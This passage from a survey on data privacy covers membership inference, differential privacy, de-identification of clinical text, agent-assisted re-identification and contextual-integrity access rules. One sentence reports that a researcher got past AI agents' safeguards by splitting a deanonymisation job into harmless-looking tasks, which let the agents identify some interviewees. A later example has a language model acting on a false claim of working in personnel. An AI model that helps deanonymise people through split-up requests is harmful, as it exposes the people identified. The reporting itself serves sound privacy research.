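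DFKD, which trains its final model only on artificial images, had the most misleading result. The attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, making it one of the two worst defences by that measure, but it looked like one of the safest when the researchers averaged over ordinary photos.

The new test found between two and more than fifty times as much exposure across the five defences as the average had shown. These rates estimate the risk to the most exposed people, and a typical person's risk is much lower. The experiments used only one collection of photos, so the exact figures may not apply to medical or financial records.

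### Artificial records that pass the usual check

Companies that share artificial records have a cheaper way to check privacy, which is to measure how closely the records resemble the originals. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested the most popular version. It takes each artificial record and finds the distance to the nearest record in the training data:

d(artificial record) = smallest distance to any training record

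One privacy test for artificial data measures the distance from each artificial record to the closest training record, then does the same for real records that the generator never saw. The data pass if the artificial records are no closer to the training data than the unseen real records are. The test usually compares the 5th percentile of each set of distances.

This check looks for copies of people's records, but an attacker can learn that someone was in the data without finding a copy. Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 artificial datasets with three generators and three sets of real records. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the check. They then ran membership inference on 100 unusual records per combination, and for some of these records the AUROC exceeded 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5.

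Ordinary records were also at risk. When the researchers attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination, the AUROC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

In one set of US census records, only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the artificial datasets when that person's record was in the training data, and in none when it was not. Anyone who finds the value in the artificial data therefore knows that this person was in the training data. The distance check misses this because country is only one field among many, and the artificial records containing the value were not the closest to the real person's record.

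A check for unique values would catch this leak but not a unique combination of ordinary values. Each such check covers a leak somebody has already thought of. PriveTAB's resemblance check has a similar weakness.

The computation needed for attacks like LiRA helps explain why distance checks are still used. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases new artificial data every week from billions of records. To run such attacks, the company would have to train many substitute generators before each release. Even then, a failed attack would not prove that the data were safe, because a better attack might succeed.

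### A guarantee that names no attack

Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting what any attack can achieve. It requires the owner of the data to add randomness to whatever they publish, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. Let M be the procedure that produces the published result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other does not. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

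P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0. No result can be more than e, or about 2.72, times as likely with the person's record as without it. If an attacker starts out thinking that the person is as likely to be in the data as not, Bayes' theorem gives

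P(person was included | result) ≤ 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) ≈ 73%

This limit applies even to attacks that nobody has invented yet and to attackers who know every other record. It depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, so someone who started out 1% confident could become at most 2.7% confident.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. An attacker who starts with 50% confidence can reach at most 95% when ε is 3 and 99.97% when ε is 8.

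δ must be very small because it allows rare but complete failures. A procedure that publishes each person's full record with a probability of 1 in 100,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. With a million people in the data, it would expose about ten of them.

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. At each step, it limits how far any one example can change the model, then adds random noise. A strong privacy guarantee needs a lot of noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

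Aerni and colleagues therefore tested DP-SGD with very little noise, so that its accuracy was close to that of the five defences. ε was above 3,000 in one version and above 100 million in another. Values this high give no useful privacy guarantee, but DP-SGD still beat the other defences. The defences that were about as accurate as the 100-million version exposed canaries at least 5.5 times as often as it did.

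This is a good reason to prefer DP-SGD in practice, but the evidence covers only the attacks the researchers tried. A company that uses a huge ε to keep its model accurate can't then claim that differential privacy protects the model against future attacks.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what a person's own record reveals, but not what others can infer about that person from everyone else's. Suppose a study finds that smokers in a town have unusually high rates of lung disease. An insurer can then raise premiums for all smokers there, including those who refused to take part. The study's results would have been almost the same if any one participant had been left out, so the guarantee holds, but the smokers may still feel exposed.

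The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If it covers a single hospital visit, the limit for a patient with 20 visits could be as weak as 20ε. Repeated releases add up in the same way, so a company that publishes new results about the same people every week with ε = 1 could reach a total ε of 52 in a year.

A differential privacy proof applies to a procedure, and the program that carries it out may have mistakes. A programmer might forget to limit the effect of one kind of example, or generate noise that an attacker can predict. Membership inference can help find such mistakes. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack that makes false claims 0.1% of the time can identify a person who was included at most 0.27% of the time. If an attack with the same false-claim rate identifies that person 10% of the time, which is 100 times as often, then ε must be at least ln 100, or about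 4.6, and the program is not providing the promised protection.

### Software that removes names and numbers

Hospitals and companies often want to share text, such as doctors' notes or customer emails, without revealing who it is about. Many use a learned recogniser to find personal details, which they then delete or replace. The recogniser gives each word in a sentence a label such as "name", "date" or "other".

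*Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* gives the example "John London complains of chest pain that started on January 1st 2012". London is usually a place, but the sentence shows it is a surname here. A recogniser learns to use such clues from text where people have marked the personal details.

Recall is the share of personal details that the program finds, and precision is the share of its removals that were personal details. A program with low recall leaves people exposed, and one with low precision removes information that researchers need.

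People also miss identifying details. *A privacy-preserving distributed filtering framework for NLP artifacts* cites a test in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for such details, with recall ranging from 63% to 94%.

### Notes from another hospital

A de-identification model may learn how one hospital writes its notes and then fail on another's. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* because most earlier studies had trained and tested on notes from the same institution. Their model's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.86 on another institution's notes in a newer test by Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), reported in *SHIELD*.

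Posada and colleagues had a large language model mark personal details in about 13,000 notes from Stanford's hospitals. They used the marked notes to train a much smaller model that a hospital could run on its own computers. Then they tested the smaller model on 1,381 other Stanford notes, which people had checked, and on i2b2 2014, an older public collection from elsewhere. The table shows the smaller model's recall.

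| Personal detail | Stanford notes | i2b2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' names | 90% | 85% |
| Patients' names | 88% | 79% |
| Hospital names | 79% | 39% |

Overall, the model found 88% of the 10,229 personal details in the Stanford notes, missing nearly one per note even on familiar data. On a third collection, of radiology reports, it found 99% of phone numbers and 94% of dates.

The researchers plausibly conclude that dates and numbers transfer well because they look much the same everywhere, while institution names do not. But in their own results, an earlier model, which they describe as trained on 46,313 radiology reports, found 87% of the hospital names in i2b2. The smaller model's trouble with hospital names may therefore have more to do with its training data than with hospital names in general.

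The earlier model had a different weakness. Its training data had no labels for web addresses, and it found none of them in the Stanford notes. This is another example of the closed-world assumption, in which a recogniser that has learned eight kinds of personal detail treats a ninth as ordinary text.

Other models cope better with unfamiliar notes, though a larger model is not necessarily safer. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) reports tests on hospital discharge summaries and a private collection of referral notes. BERT, a fairly small language model, had precision and recall near 99% whichever kind of note it trained on. Qwen-7B, a much larger model, lost nearly 30 percentage points in one test on the kind it had not trained on.

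### Other languages and kinds of text

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested a free OpenAI filter that removes personal details from text, using 32 datasets in 14 languages. Its F1 was 0.855 on artificial text similar to what it was probably trained on, but 0.464 on artificial medical text, mostly because it removed too much. It still found 82% of the personal details in the medical text, but only a third of what it removed was labelled as personal.

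The filter did far worse on people's names in other alphabets, with an F1 of 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian, compared with 0.40 in English. The low scores are more likely due to a lack of training text than to the filter splitting words in some alphabets into more pieces, a possibility Uppala considered. The filter also splits Hindi words into many pieces, but it scored 0.27 there.

The sentences used for these language scores came from encyclopaedic and news text, which mostly names public figures, while the filter is designed to detect private people. Some of its misses may therefore be by design, which could explain the low English score but would not explain why Ukrainian is about fifteen times worse than English.

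Training on a few local examples seemed to help a lot. Uppala trained another model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 100 labeled examples of customer-support messages in French, German or Spanish. Its F1 was 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for OpenAI's filter without extra training. However, the scoring favoured XLM-RoBERTa, which got credit for any overlap with a detail, while the filter had to find each detail's exact beginning and end. Local examples probably help, but this comparison can't show how many a company would need.

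### What rules and dictionaries add

Some personal details have a fixed form, so a person can write a rule to find them. An email address contains an @ sign and a domain, and most credit card numbers satisfy an arithmetic check. A short rule would also find most of the web addresses that the radiology model missed. Such rules need no training examples, and many work in any hospital.

Dictionaries help identify names, but they have trouble with words like "London" and "Parkinson", which may or may not be surnames. They also miss names that are misspelled or aren't listed. A hospital can reduce these errors by searching each note for the patient's own name and address, which it already has on file.

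A dictionary can also list the words that are safe to keep. The program then removes every other word, including names it has never seen. Like a specification for a network protocol, the list can exclude legitimate new items, so a new drug's name would be removed until somebody added it. A surname that is also an ordinary word would stay.

Philter, introduced by Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, is a well-known clinical program of this kind. *Synthetic4Health* says that it combines rules with language-processing models and outperforms older tools such as PhysioNet and Scrubber, particularly in recall.

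Rules can also supply the training labels. *Automatic de-identification of French electronic health records* describes using rules and knowledge bases to label personal details in French discharge summaries, then training a neural network on those labels. The network reached an average F1 of about 0.97 and outperformed rule-based systems, perhaps because it could also use the surrounding words. It also performed well on other kinds of hospital documents.

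On Uppala's data, though, hand-written knowledge was less effective than more training. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, which combines pattern rules with a learned recogniser for names, had an F1 of 0.27 on the medical text, compared with 0.46 for OpenAI's filter. Uppala used Presidio's default settings, and a hospital that added rules for its own record numbers might do better.

### Recognising people from context

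Even a program that removed every name, date and number could leave enough information to identify someone. If a note said that a retired lighthouse keeper broke his hip at his granddaughter's wedding, many people in his town would know who he was.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They assumed an attacker knows three facts about a person, which they took at random from that person's original record and reworded. They used a search program to look for the cleaned record that best matched the facts, then used a language model to judge how much of the original information that record still contained.

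After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool cleaned the records, the attack could still recover 74% of the information, compared with 85% from unaltered records. The tool therefore removed about an eighth of what the attack could recover. The search program picked the right record 79% of the time after cleaning and 92% of the time without it.

The records in this test were patient descriptions from medical exam questions, which seldom include names or addresses, so the tool had little to remove. Much of the remaining 74% was medical detail that a researcher would want to keep. But 74% also remained in real conversations with ChatGPT, and the search program found the right conversation 82% of the time.

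A stronger method used a language model to guess personal attributes such as age, job and location, then rewrite the text to hide them, repeating this three times. It reduced the remaining information in the medical records to 47%. However, it hides only the attributes on its list, so an attacker can still use other facts.

Xin and colleagues also generated artificial medical records with differential privacy. With ε = 3, only 8% of the information remained, but the records were useless for their purpose. A language model answered 41% of the exam questions correctly with them and 44% with no patient description. One record also contradicted itself, describing a patient as in good general health with no abnormalities but with pain throughout his back and limbs.

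Raising ε to 1,024 barely improved the records, with 42% of answers correct. Records generated without differential privacy increased this to 61% but retained 48% of the original information.

### When the attacker can search the web

AI agents that can search the web make these attacks much easier. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI, including 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available AI agents to search for publications that matched the work described in 24 of the scientists' interviews. The agents linked six interviews to specific publications, and in some cases this identified the interviewee. Li got around the agents' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

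*AgentDoxx* (2026) describes a later method that identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same interviews. These are small samples of people whose work is public, and Li's 24 interviews all mentioned specific projects. Most people are probably harder to identify, but removing the scientists' names did not protect those who described their research.

The same change affects data released long ago. Netflix once published film ratings without customers' names, and researchers showed that they could identify some customers by matching the ratings with other information. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated this with AI agents. When the attacker had the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a traditional matching method. A data owner who had judged the risk by the older method would have underestimated it, and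 could not recall data that others had already copied.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a defence called AURA, in which an AI agent tries to identify a person from the text, as an attacker would, and records the clues it used. A language model then rewrites those clues. This should protect better than deleting names, but only against the clues the agent found. A later agent might find others, or use a web page that did not exist when AURA cleaned the text.

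### Rules about who may pass what to whom

A rule that removes phone numbers can be complete because we can specify what a phone number looks like. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no such specification exists for private information in general, because privacy depends on context. A patient's diagnosis is appropriate in a letter to a specialist but not in one to an employer.

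Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, takes this as its starting point. It judges each transfer of information by the norms of the setting. *Context Reasoner* (2025) lists five things that matter: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition for sending it, such as the person's consent. It expresses the test in logic:

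a set of transfers is acceptable if, for every transfer, some rule p makes p(subject, sender, recipient, information) true

A privacy rule might let a hospital send anonymised patient records to researchers if the patients consented. If no rule permits a transfer, the system refuses it. This helps against new attacks, because an attacker who invents a new excuse for seeing a record still needs a rule that permits it.

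The formula is too simple for real laws, which also contain prohibitions. US health law generally lets a hospital tell an insurer about a treatment in order to get paid, but a patient who pays the full cost can ask the hospital not to. In the formula, the first rule alone would permit the transfer, so a working system needs a way for the exception to override it.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) traces the approach of writing contextual norms in formal logic to a 2006 paper by Barth and colleagues. *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026) describes a system that represents policies as logical rules, detects violations automatically and scores how serious they are.

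*Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses explicit rules to determine which documents a language model receives in AI assistants that search a company's documents. In many such assistants, the model itself decides whether a document is appropriate for the person asking. *Privacy Conductor* argues that these judgements can change with small variations in the input, so the same request might succeed on one occasion and fail on another.

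Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a colleague's medical leave and claims to be from the personnel department. A language model might act on the claim. A rule that checks the employee's actual role would withhold the document from the model, so the model couldn't reveal its contents however the request was worded. Ordinary access controls can also check roles, but a role alone doesn't show why someone needs a document. The paper's comparison of designs lists the condition for each transfer as explicit in its own system and missing from purely role-based access control.

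That comparison covers what each design can express, not how many improper disclosures it prevents. A useful test would need cases that have reliable answers and that the rule writers had not seen. Court decisions are one source, and PrivaCI-Bench already uses them to test language models. Researchers could set a cut-off date, as suggested for KnowML's graph, and test the rules only on later decisions.

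Explicit rules also rely on correct descriptions of the documents. If a learned classifier labels an unfamiliar kind of medical form as an ordinary office document, the system will apply the wrong norm and release the form. Several documents that are each permitted can also together reveal something that no rule would allow. A staff rota, a list of cancelled meetings and an anonymised sickness report may each be harmless, but a colleague who reads all three could work out who is ill.
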